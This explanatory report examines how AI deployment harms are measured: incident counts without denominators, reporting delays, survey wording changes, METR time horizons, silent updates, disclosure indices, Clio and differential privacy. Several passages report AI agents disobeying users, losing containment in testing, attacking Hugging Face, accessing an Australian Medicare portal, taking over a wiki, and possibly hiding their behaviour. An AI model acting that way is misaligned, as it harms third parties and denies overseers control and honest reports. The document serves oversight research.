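| Share reported, first month | Share reported, second month | True rate per million, first month | True rate per million, second month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 15 | 12 | Down 20% |
| 10% | 8% | 15 | 15 | None |
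| 10% | 5% | 15 | 24 | Up 60% |
| 10% | 20% | 15 | 6 | Down 60% |

The conclusion reverses if the share of incidents reported falls by more than a fifth, for example from 10% to 7%, and nobody knows the real share that accurately.

The share of incidents that people report may change for several reasons. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and the publicity may have led more users to recognise and post similar behaviour, which would have raised the Observatory's figure for that month. But people may stop posting about behaviour that no longer surprises them, and as agents work for longer without supervision, there may be nobody watching when something goes wrong. Agents that became better at concealing their behaviour would also lower the reported share, so the count could fall because the problem had become worse.

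Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to allow for some of this by comparing incidents with the number of posts. Posts that passed the filter increased 1.7-fold, and general complaints about AI increased 1.3-fold. These comparisons help rule out the possibility that people simply posted more about AI, but they don't measure how much people used agents. Several companies released more capable agents during the five months. If the number of agent sessions also rose about fivefold, greater use could explain the whole increase in incidents. The researchers acknowledge that they have no denominator and therefore can't estimate how prone models are to this behaviour.

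Session totals, which providers can calculate from their logs, could measure exposure. The probability of reporting is harder to obtain. One way to estimate it is to ask a random sample of developers whether an agent disobeyed them last month and whether they posted about it. Another is to compare two independent lists, as ecologists do when they estimate animal populations. Suppose the Observatory finds 300 incidents and a separate reporting form receives 100, of which 20 are also on the Observatory's list. The Observatory caught 20% of the form's incidents, which suggests that its 300 are about 20% of a true total of 1,500. The real total would probably be higher, because dramatic cases are more likely to appear on both lists.

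### News reports, individual reports and company figures

The OECD's monitor covers far more kinds of AI than the Observatory does. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. It therefore includes an incident only if journalists have reported it. The AI Incident Database also relies on news, together with voluntary submissions. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, calls such records "essential but selective". They will usually include a death or a lawsuit, but not an agent lying about having saved a file. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their incidents in the AI Incident Database. An incident rate calculated from these databases would partly measure journalists' interest in AI.

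In the OECD entry for the July figures, an AI system wrote the explanation of why the event counts as an incident. The explanation mentions "injury to persons via cyberattacks", but the Observatory said that most of its cases caused no significant harm. The explanation seems to mix the Observatory's cases with other events in the same news coverage, so a researcher who used such explanations to count injuries would get a misleading total.

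*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting reports from the people an AI system affects. An administrator sets up a reporting channel for one system, such as a chatbot or a bank's loan algorithm. People report experiences that seem wrong to them, the administrator looks for patterns across the reports, and certain patterns lead to action. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system or an outside body. Unlike the Observatory, a reporting channel could collect reports from people who are not users, such as loan applicants whom an algorithm rejected.

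The proposed reporting system is modelled on the American one for adverse events after vaccination. One report of a heart problem proves little, since some people would have had heart problems anyway. Officials investigate if reports of the same problem are much more common after one vaccine than would normally be expected. A similar system for AI might show, for instance, that when a program writes doctors' notes, its errors cluster around medicines taken on a schedule. A hospital could then warn its doctors without knowing the exact error rate.

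Dai and colleagues also describe a case in which social media served as the reporting channel. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users began to post examples of it flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But the problem affected almost everyone and was easy to show in a funny screenshot. Reports of a fault that only affected people asking about one rare disease would probably not have spread in the same way. A permanent reporting channel would give such people a way to report the fault, although they would still have to notice it and take the trouble to report it. Dai and colleagues know of no such channel in mainstream use for AI.

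A company can avoid the reporting problem by searching its own traffic. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI claimed about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Outside observers could not have produced these figures, because people rarely post such conversations and journalists hear of only a few.

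The figures have a denominator and don't depend on anyone deciding to complain, but they describe the state of the users rather than the behaviour of the model. A person in crisis who gets a good answer has not suffered an incident, so the figures are closer to a measure of how many people could be exposed to the most dangerous kind of bad advice. Detection errors also replace gaps in reporting as the weak point. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those errors would make up two thirds of the 0.15%. OpenAI chose the categories and did the measuring. To check either, outsiders would need access to a sample of the conversations, with proper protection for the users.

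### What outsiders miss

The Observatory removes experiments from its data, so it would probably not count the Hugging Face attack, which began in a company's test environment. That rule makes sense for a study of ordinary use, but it leaves some of the most serious incidents of 2026 out of the Observatory's total. These incidents happen inside companies, so users can't post about them, and outsiders usually depend on the company or the victim to disclose them.

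Companies can take months to report an incident. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not receive a report until 10 September, 84 days later. An outsider who published a count of June's serious incidents before then would have left this one out. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported similar cases months after they happened.

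Reporting delays distort trends as well as totals. Suppose 100 serious incidents happen every month, and outsiders learn of 40 in the same month, 30 a month later and 30 the month after that. A chart published at the end of June would show 100 for April, 70 for May and 40 for June. Readers would see a steep improvement although the number of incidents had not changed. Anyone who publishes incident counts should therefore date each incident by when it happened, revise old months as reports arrive and mark the latest months as incomplete.

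Some incidents never reach the public because the company's definition excludes them. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki in spring 2026. OpenAI knew but said nothing until the press found out. It later said that the episode was not a security incident and that it resembled behaviour it had already reported. The second reason might be acceptable for a research paper, where one good example can be enough, but incidents can't be counted if repeated cases are left out.

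In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, OpenAI promised to disclose more and released six reports, one of which dated from October 2025. CNA notes OpenAI's warning that these were not a full account of known cases and did not show how often such behaviour occurs. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company, have no fixed timetable, so the incidents that outsiders most need to hear about could be the last to appear.

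A much larger count came two months later, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the safety of its testing. He called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK reports that the figure came from OpenAI, which allegedly told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure therefore counts alleged losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

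Even the state's descriptions differ. In The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the attorney general's office refers both to at least 80 "cyber incidents" and to at least 80 losses of control. If an agent copied a file to the wrong place inside OpenAI's network, that might be a loss of control but not what most people would call a cyber incident. The office also says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the cases. Without those answers, outsiders can't tell how many were near misses, how many had victims, or whether they include any of the six published reports.

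They also lack the denominator. Eighty losses of control in 1,000 test runs would mean that OpenAI regularly failed to contain its agents, while 80 in 100 million would suggest that failures were rare, though at least one was very serious. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. That may be true, but a fair comparison would need counts from the other companies using the same definition, and some idea of how hard each had looked. A company that barely monitored its agents could report far fewer than 80 incidents and still be more dangerous.

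## Keeping the figures comparable over time

A series break is a change in definition or method that means later figures cannot be compared with earlier ones. Any long-running AI indicator will probably have several, because the products change faster than the questions and tests used to measure them. Someone may reword a question, a test may become too easy for the best models, or a company may change a model without telling anyone. If nobody marks the break, readers will attribute a sudden jump in the figures to a change in the world rather than in the method.

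### When the question changes

From September 2023 the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% to 5.4% by February 2024, according to *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024), and reached about 10% in autumn 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions" instead. A firm that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, gives 17.3% for November, and *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives about 18% for the end of the year. A chart combining both series would show AI use nearly doubling in a few months, even though the question changed during that time.

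The simplest way to link the two series is to multiply every old figure by 1.8 (18 ÷ 10), which turns the 3.7% of September 2023 into about 6.7%. On this estimate, use grew 2.7-fold by the end of 2025, whereas comparing the raw figures would suggest almost fivefold growth.

The calculation assumes the whole jump came from the new wording, but more firms were also adopting AI. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* dates the last reading on the old wording to 5 October 2025, so the published series don't overlap. Allen reports that the old figure grew by 68% in the year to September. At that pace, it would have risen from 10% to about 10.9% by early December. The ratio would then be 1.65, and the linked figure for September 2023 would be 6.1%.

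The ratio also can't hold at every level, because 1.8 times 60% is more than 100%. An alternative is to assume that the new wording adds a fixed eight percentage points, which would put September 2023 at 11.7%. This is possible, since many firms may have tried chatbots for marketing and office work first. The series nearly meet at only one point, so the data can't show which assumption is better.

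Allen found that the jump between the two series also varied by industry, from 47% in professional services to 159% in manufacturing, which implies old rates of about 23% and 5%. Multiplying those rates by the national ratio would give about 41% for professional services, where the Bureau measured 33%, and about 8% for manufacturing, where it measured about 12%. The national ratio itself could therefore have been different in 2023 if a different mix of industries was using AI.

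A link borrowed from another survey can be much less accurate. In European data, the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is on average five times the share that use it in production. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) applies this relationship to the United States, where 10% of firms used AI in production in October 2025. This implied that 45.4% used it for some purpose, but the new question gave 17%. One possible reason is that the European survey lists eight AI technologies, which may remind firms of uses they would overlook when answering a general question, but nobody knows which questionnaire is more accurate.

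The Bureau could have avoided most of this guesswork by giving each wording to a random half of its respondents for one round. A typical round at the end of 2025 had about 20,000 responses. With 10,000 responses to each wording, and ignoring the survey's weights, a measured ratio of 1.8 would have had a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 1.9. The Bureau could still ask part of its sample the old question, but this would give the ratio for today's firms.

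An extra set of AI questions, which ran from November 2025 to February 2026, offers a partial substitute. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), the questions covered which functions firms used AI for, including production. The same poster shows how easily an old definition can persist. A note still explains current AI use as use "in producing goods or services", months after the Bureau dropped that wording.

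The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the figure on the new question stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) describes a proposal to add three AI questions to the regular survey, covering generative AI and changes in staffing. Adding questions is safer than rewording existing ones. But only firms that report using AI would see the added questions, so changing the main question again would also change which firms answer them.

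### When the test becomes too easy

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, publishes one of the best-known measures of AI progress. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to models and fits a curve of this form:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

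Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the horizon is one hour, the model should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures capability rather than deployment, but it is a useful example because METR has documented its revisions unusually well. Any deployment indicator that relies on a test, such as the share of staged sabotage that a company's oversight catches, could have the same problems.

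In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original task suite. It increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and it changed or removed tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. It also moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK's AI Security Institute. METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available. Because the tasks and the software changed together, readers can't tell from the published horizons alone how much each change contributed.

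Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that had results on both versions. He fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons:

log₂(new horizon) = *a* + 1.206 × log₂(old horizon)

If the new horizons were a fixed multiple of the old ones, the slope would be 1. The estimated slope is 1.206, so two models whose old horizons differ by a factor of eight have new horizons that differ by a factor of about 12. Progress therefore looks faster on the new version even though the models are the same. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the true effect could be negligible or large. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 31 models measured on both versions, more than twice as many as METR re-estimated.

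In March, METR (2026) discussed a mistake it had just fixed in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The fix reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. If the best model's horizon had risen from one hour to eight hours in a year, it would have doubled every four months. Correcting only the later figure, to 6.4 hours, would lengthen the doubling time to about four and a half months, even though the models' answers had not changed.

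By then, METR's task suite was also running out of tasks that were difficult for the best models. To estimate a horizon well, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from five to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). If horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. When Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, METR cautioned that results at this level were noisy (Faster, Please!, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with that suite.

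On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

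Longer tasks let the test measure more capable models, but open-ended ones also change what it measures. If METR had added open-ended tasks to the old suite, a model that was excellent at coding and poor at judgement could have seemed to get worse when it hadn't changed. It makes more sense to start a separate series for judgement and continue the coding series with longer tasks. Even then, the human times for the longest tasks will probably depend more on estimates, since few people will spend weeks on a task to calibrate a test.

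### When the model changes behind its name

Even when researchers use the same test for years, a change to the model can break the series. The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered developers a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and over 19 months it used that name for ten successive releases. Someone who tested "deepseek-chat" every month would have been testing several different models, though DeepSeek's release notes recorded the changes.

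*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how much companies disclose about such changes. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects how a deployed system behaves but that no public record links to a named version and date. A company can make such an update without altering the model itself, for example by changing the hidden instructions that accompany each request, adding a safety filter, or sending some requests to a cheaper model.

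Abraham and Bucknall wrote a scorecard of 29 questions and applied it to nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They scored seven hosting services separately. One researcher did the scoring from public documents and ordinary customer access, and the other checked whether the evidence supported each score. The nine companies' scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, with an average of 16.4 out of 37.

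| What an outsider can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered versions | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a fixed version that customers can select | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the version that each general name currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Release notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9, in part |
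| A way to check that the company is serving the version it tested | 0 of 9 |

Most of these companies publish serious safety results, but customers can't confirm that the results describe the model they are using. Chatbot users know even less, because none of the seven companies with a comparable chatbot discloses which dated version is answering at a given time. Outside testing might help, but six of the nine companies restrict it in their terms of service, either explicitly or through clauses about competing products. Cohere, which has the highest percentage score, prohibits using its service for benchmarking.

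The technology for better records exists. The hosting service Replicate identifies each version by a hash, a code calculated from the files, so a tester can later confirm that they have not changed. For a product such as ChatGPT, the hash or some other record would also have to cover the filters and hidden instructions.

The scorecard measures disclosure, so a company's score doesn't show how many silent updates it has made. Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure only once, so their results don't show whether it is improving.

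A deployment indicator can still be correct after a silent update. Suppose a new filter reduces serious incidents from 15 to 12 per million sessions. The indicator should fall, because users are safer. But without a record of the filter, a regulator might credit a new training method or more careful users, and another company might copy that method instead of the filter.

Under Abraham and Bucknall's proposal, a large change in a model's capability or refusal rate would trigger a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in answers to a large set of prompts would require updated documentation, and changing a component, such as a filter or the hidden instructions, would require a log entry within a fixed period. The log seems the most useful for monitoring, because a company can record the date of a change without first deciding how much drift matters. The drift test is easier to game, because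 a company could keep the model's answers steady on questions it expects while changing the rest, although testers could make this harder by keeping some questions secret.

### Which climate rules could work for AI

Climate scientists face the same problem when a weather station gets a new thermometer or moves to a different field. Under GCOS's rules, the station should run the old and new instruments together for a time and document any changes. Scientists also need to keep the raw data so that they can recalculate the whole series if they later find an error.

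Recording changes is the easiest of these to adopt. Companies presumably keep internal records already, since their engineers need to know what to undo when an update goes wrong. If companies object that publishing the details of a safety filter would help attackers, the public entry could give only the date and the component, and an auditor could receive the details.

Running two methods side by side is easy for surveys but can be harder for measurements that depend on a commercial model. The Loss of Control Observatory, for example, used Claude Opus 4.6 to decide which posts on X counted as incidents. Once Anthropic retires that model, the Observatory will be unable to use it to classify new posts. Costa cites research in which the same answers received different scores after researchers replaced the model that judged them. The Observatory could limit this problem by having the old and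 new models score the same few thousand posts while both are available. An open-weight model would be safer still, even if it were slightly less accurate, because the Observatory could keep its own copy indefinitely.

Hosting services sometimes give observers extra time for this. Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3 Haiku directly on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's hosting service listed it until 10 September. An observer who missed the first date had another 143 days to run a comparison, assuming the two services delivered the same model.

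METR's published data show why it is worth keeping the raw results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to check METR's assumption that task difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly changes between about two and 30 minutes, which could not have been found from the published horizons alone. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

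Keeping the raw data is harder with chat logs, which contain private conversations that people may want deleted. A company could label each conversation in detail and delete the text, but then nobody could reclassify the conversations under a new scheme. Keeping the text of a small sample in a secure place, with users' consent, would be a reasonable compromise.

AI monitoring also needs a rule for converting the thresholds that trigger regulatory action when a definition changes. Suppose a regulator must investigate any company with more than ten incidents per million sessions, and a broader definition then finds 1.8 times as many incidents. A company's rate of six would become 10.8, and the regulator would have to investigate it even though its product had not changed. Whoever changes the definition should publish a converted threshold at the same time. If the ratio is as uncertain as it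 is for the Census question, the regulator could pause automatic penalties for the first few quarters but keep the requirement to investigate.

### An audit of the evidence for forecasts

Costa compared METR's two versions as part of a wider audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, covering public records up to 12 August 2026. He had set out to predict when AI would reach certain milestones, but concluded that the available measurements couldn't support the analysis without strong extra assumptions.

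His sample contains 62 systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight. He found estimates of training compute, the total computing used to train a model, for 43 systems and METR time horizons for 26, but only seven systems have both. All 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate but no METR horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed systems have no compute estimate, including all those from 2026. Anyone who plots capability against training compute therefore relies on seven models, probably older ones.

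The evidence also comes from few sources. METR's programme produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results that Costa counted, or 73%. An error in METR's method could affect all 52 at once, as the March correction partly did, so they provide much less confirmation than 52 independent results would.

Costa also tested a link between MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. With six models, the slope was 1.98 when he used the logarithms of the scores, 1.31 with the raw percentages, and 0.98 with log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). MMLU-Pro therefore looks like MMLU with a constant shift on the log-odds scale, but not on the logarithmic scale. Choosing between these scales is similar to choosing whether to multiply the Census figures by 1.8 or add eight points to them.

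Costa chose the 62 systems himself and warns that the list isn't complete. The exact count of seven therefore matters less than the pattern, which would probably hold for a different selection because companies with closed models have largely stopped publishing their training compute. Companies may have much better private records, but outside forecasters can't use them.

One proposal is to replace the search for a single best score with a versioned set of measures covering resources, reliability, long tasks, safety, human preferences and results in real workplaces. Each result would list the test version, the exact model, its tools, its computing budget and the scoring method. Whenever researchers revised a test, they would run the old and new versions on a group of models chosen to cover the whole range of old scores.

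The set would also include a "sentinel panel" of open-weight models that researchers test repeatedly. Nobody can withdraw these models or alter them secretly, so if their scores change by more than chance would explain, something in the test must have changed. Such a panel would have helped METR, which could not retest some of its older models. But open-weight models tend to be weaker than the best closed ones, so the panel would be least informative about the hardest tasks, where METR's measurements are already poor.

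Observers could do the same with a fixed collection of transcripts, kept with the users' permission. Before switching to a new incident classifier, they would run it on these transcripts and publish how its results differ from the old classifier's. They would have to add new transcripts every year, because a collection from 2024 would include little agent activity and almost none of the behaviour that a classifier now needs to recognise.

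## Why usage data stay inside companies, and technical ways to release them

Even with agreed definitions, observers may have nothing to measure, because a few companies hold most records of how people use AI. A few of the companies' reasons for not sharing these records prevent anyone from inspecting the data, but most rule out only the release of raw conversations and would still allow a company to publish counts.

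### Obstacles and whom they bind

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and divorces, so holders of consumer chats cannot simply publish them. Privacy policies also limit how long chats are kept. Under a 2025 policy, Anthropic keeps a consumer's chats for five years if the person allows training on them and otherwise deletes them after 30 days, according to Lupa.cz's *Claude nově chce využívat data z chatů k trénování AI*. If an observer learned in June of a fault that began in March, the conversations from March would remain only for users who had allowed training.

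Contracts with business customers can prevent even the developer from examining usage data. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all customers' data from its most powerful models for 30 days, to help it spot new kinds of cyberattack. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* describes the compromise that followed in November, after customers objected. Business customers may now store the 30 days of records on their own cloud services and hold the encryption keys. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the records for signs of an attack. If it finds any, the customer receives the details, but Anthropic learns only that there was an alert, so it can count alerts but can't check how many were false.

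OpenAI offers eligible business customers "zero data retention", under which it stores none of their requests or answers. It is also testing "private inference", which would hide requests and answers from OpenAI even while its models were processing them.

Anthropic's compromise suggests a way to get indicators from business customers. The same kind of software could count agent sessions, or payments made without approval, and send out only the totals. Customers would have to agree to this, and some would probably refuse.

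Trade secrets are another obstacle. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), a paper from Anthropic, says that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data even when this would be in the public interest. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that information AI companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes with outside evaluators over what the evaluators may publish.

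The table separates what each obstacle rules out from what an outsider could still obtain.

| Obstacle | Whom it binds | What an outsider could still get |
|---|---|---|
| User privacy | Anyone who holds consumer chats | Counts, and descriptions of large groups |
| Contracts that forbid inspection | Developers and hosts that serve businesses | Billing totals, or counts from software on the customer's side |
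| Trade secrets | Developers, hosts and application builders | Totals for several companies combined |
| Findings that would help attackers | Whoever makes the discovery | The number of cases, without the method |
| Use through another firm's cloud | The developer | The same figures, if the host or customer will supply them |
| Zero retention or private inference | The provider | Billing totals, but no later study of the content |
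| Open-weight models on private machines | Everyone | Surveys and conversations that users donate |

Only the last two rows describe cases where the content is entirely inaccessible. When a model runs on another firm's cloud, the difficulty is mostly that an observer has to approach more companies. For example, customers can use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, so an observer who wanted complete figures would need the cooperation of Amazon and Google as well as Anthropic.

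Usage data from internal deployment should be easier to release in some respects. When a developer's staff use its own models on its own servers, there is no customer contract to respect, and the company can tell employees that it will log their work. Trade secrets and security are still obstacles, but they are reasons to report in confidence or in totals, not to withhold the data entirely.

### How little companies disclose

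*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they tell the public about their leading model. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed on 89% of the 1,300 scores. The companies could then correct or add to their disclosures, and these changes raised the average score by almost ten points.

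The final average was 41 out of 100. Three groups of indicators concern deployment. Usage data (five indicators) includes how much people use the model, for what purposes and where. Impact (seven) covers who the users are and which products contain the model. Post-deployment monitoring (seven) covers incident reporting, user feedback and rules for outside testers.

| Company | Usage data | Impact | Post-deployment monitoring |
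|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| IBM | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 60% | 29% | 57% |
| AI21 Labs | 20% | 71% | 71% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 14% | 71% |
| Amazon | 20% | 0% | 57% |
| Midjourney | 20% | 29% | 0% |
| Google | 0% | 29% | 43% |
| Mistral | 0% | 14% | 43% |
| Meta | 0% | 14% | 29% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI (each) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 25% | 29% | 43% |

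Even these low averages overstate how much companies disclose. Wan and colleagues give a point to a company that says it doesn't have the information and names the party that does. IBM and Writer sell mainly to businesses, and both said they don't know how much customers use their models or for what. Writer scored 100% this way, but a reader of its report still wouldn't learn how people use its model. Without IBM and Writer, the average for usage data would be about 13%. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its leading model.

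The differences between companies also show that much of the secrecy is a choice. OpenAI and Google both run popular chatbots, so they almost certainly have the data. Anthropic has similar reasons for secrecy but scored 60%, mostly because it publishes studies of its own users.

It is less clear that disclosure is getting worse. The average fell from 58 in 2024, which Wan and colleagues interpret as a reversal of earlier progress. But 55 of the 100 indicators were new in 2025 and only nine were unchanged. The researchers deliberately made some of the others stricter, and they added companies such as xAI. These changes make the two years' averages so hard to compare that they can't show how much of the fall is real. Comparing individual disclosures is safer. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

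### Grouping conversations automatically

Anthropic bases many of its published studies on Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. The system lets analysts see what large numbers of people are doing without reading anyone's chats. Tamkin and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants, leaving out private details. If Maria from Leeds asks for help with a letter about her landlord's broken boiler, the answer might be "drafting a complaint about housing repairs".
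2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and puts answers with similar numbers into the same group.
3. The system discards every group that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. Claude writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, again leaving out private details.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

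Step 3 needs both minimums because one person who sent 500 similar requests would create a large group of conversations, and a description of that group would describe only that person.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it put 94% of them in the right broad category. They also audited its output for 5,000 real conversations and found no group that revealed private data.

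Clio's minimum group sizes make it poor at finding rare harms. Suppose a harm occurs in one conversation out of 100,000 and the system discards groups smaller than 50. A sample of 250,000 conversations would contain two or three cases, and Clio would discard them. Lowering the minimum would weaken privacy, and Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* promises that each result will represent a "meaningful diversity of users". A larger sample would be better. Five million conversations should contain about 50 cases and would cost roughly $2,400 at the 2024 price, although this only works if the software groups the cases together.

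An outsider has to trust the company's choice of sample and Claude's reading of it. The 94% figure is reassuring for broad topics but not for rare harms, because even a low error rate can then produce a large share of false cases, as with the Loss of Control Observatory's posts. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong with every one, and recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable". Anthropic's own instructions also encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly, which can make a group sound worse than the conversations in it.

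### Adding noise to the counts

Minimum group sizes don't stop people from working out hidden figures by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, users' frustration was low in 70% of a group of 100 conversations and medium in 29%, so anyone can work out that it was high in the one remaining conversation. Similarly, if a company published the number of users who discussed bankruptcy before and after Maria closed her account, the difference could reveal whether she was one of them.

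Differential privacy prevents this by adding a random number to each count before publication. It limits how much anyone can learn from the presence of one person's data. For every possible published result:

probability with Maria's data ≤ e^ε × probability without Maria's data

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect people better. If ε is 0.5, including Maria or leaving her out can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely (e^0.5), so a reader who sees the result learns very little about her.

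For counts, the usual choice is noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its spread depends on a scale *b*:

*b* = (most that one person can change the count) ÷ ε

standard deviation = √2 × *b*

If each user can add only one to the count and ε is 0.5, then *b* is 2 and the standard deviation of the noise is about 2.8. The noise will be smaller than six in either direction in 95% of cases.

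Suppose that in one month 1,200 users asked a chatbot about a medicine and 12 of them received dangerous advice. Noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 is only about 0.2% of the larger count, but it is about 24% of the smaller one, so the company might easily publish 8 or 16 instead of 12. Trends are even harder to measure. If the true number of dangerous answers rose from six to 12, the noise in the difference would have a standard deviation of four, and readers couldn't be confident that anything had changed. Counts of the rarest harms, which are often the ones that matter most, are therefore the hardest to publish accurately in this way.

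The amount of noise also depends on what the company counts. If it counted conversations, up to 20 per user, one person could change the total by 20, and the standard deviation of the noise would rise to about 57. That is 5% of the count of 1,200 but nearly five times the count of 12. It would be better to count each affected user once and report separately how often the problem happened to a typical affected user.

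Repetition is a bigger problem for indicators, because each new figure reveals a little more about anyone who appears in it. In the worst case the values of ε add up, so 12 monthly figures at 0.5 give a total of 6 for someone who appears in all of them, which is very weak protection. To keep the yearly total at 0.5, the company would need an ε of about 0.04 each month. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 34, which would make a monthly count of 12 useless.

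Publishing counts of rare harms once a year would make the noise smaller relative to the count. Twelve cases a month make 144 a year, and noise of 2.8 is only 2% of that, but a regulator might then wait up to a year to learn of a dangerous fault. Combining several companies' counts before adding the noise would be faster. For the most serious cases, reporting each one confidentially to an authority makes more sense than publishing a noisy total.

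Differential privacy is much easier to apply to numbers than to text. Tamkin and colleagues did not use it for Clio because the system produces written descriptions, and relied on several informal safeguards instead.

The noise makes published counts harder to trust. If the true count were 12 and a company published seven, readers couldn't tell whether the noise had lowered the figure by five or the company had left out five cases. Someone with access to the original count and the program that generates the noise would have to check.

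### Sending the question to the data

Outsiders can also use a remote query, in which they write a question and the company runs it, so that the conversations never leave its servers. METR and groups at Stanford University and the University of Oxford tried this with Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic says it believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026).

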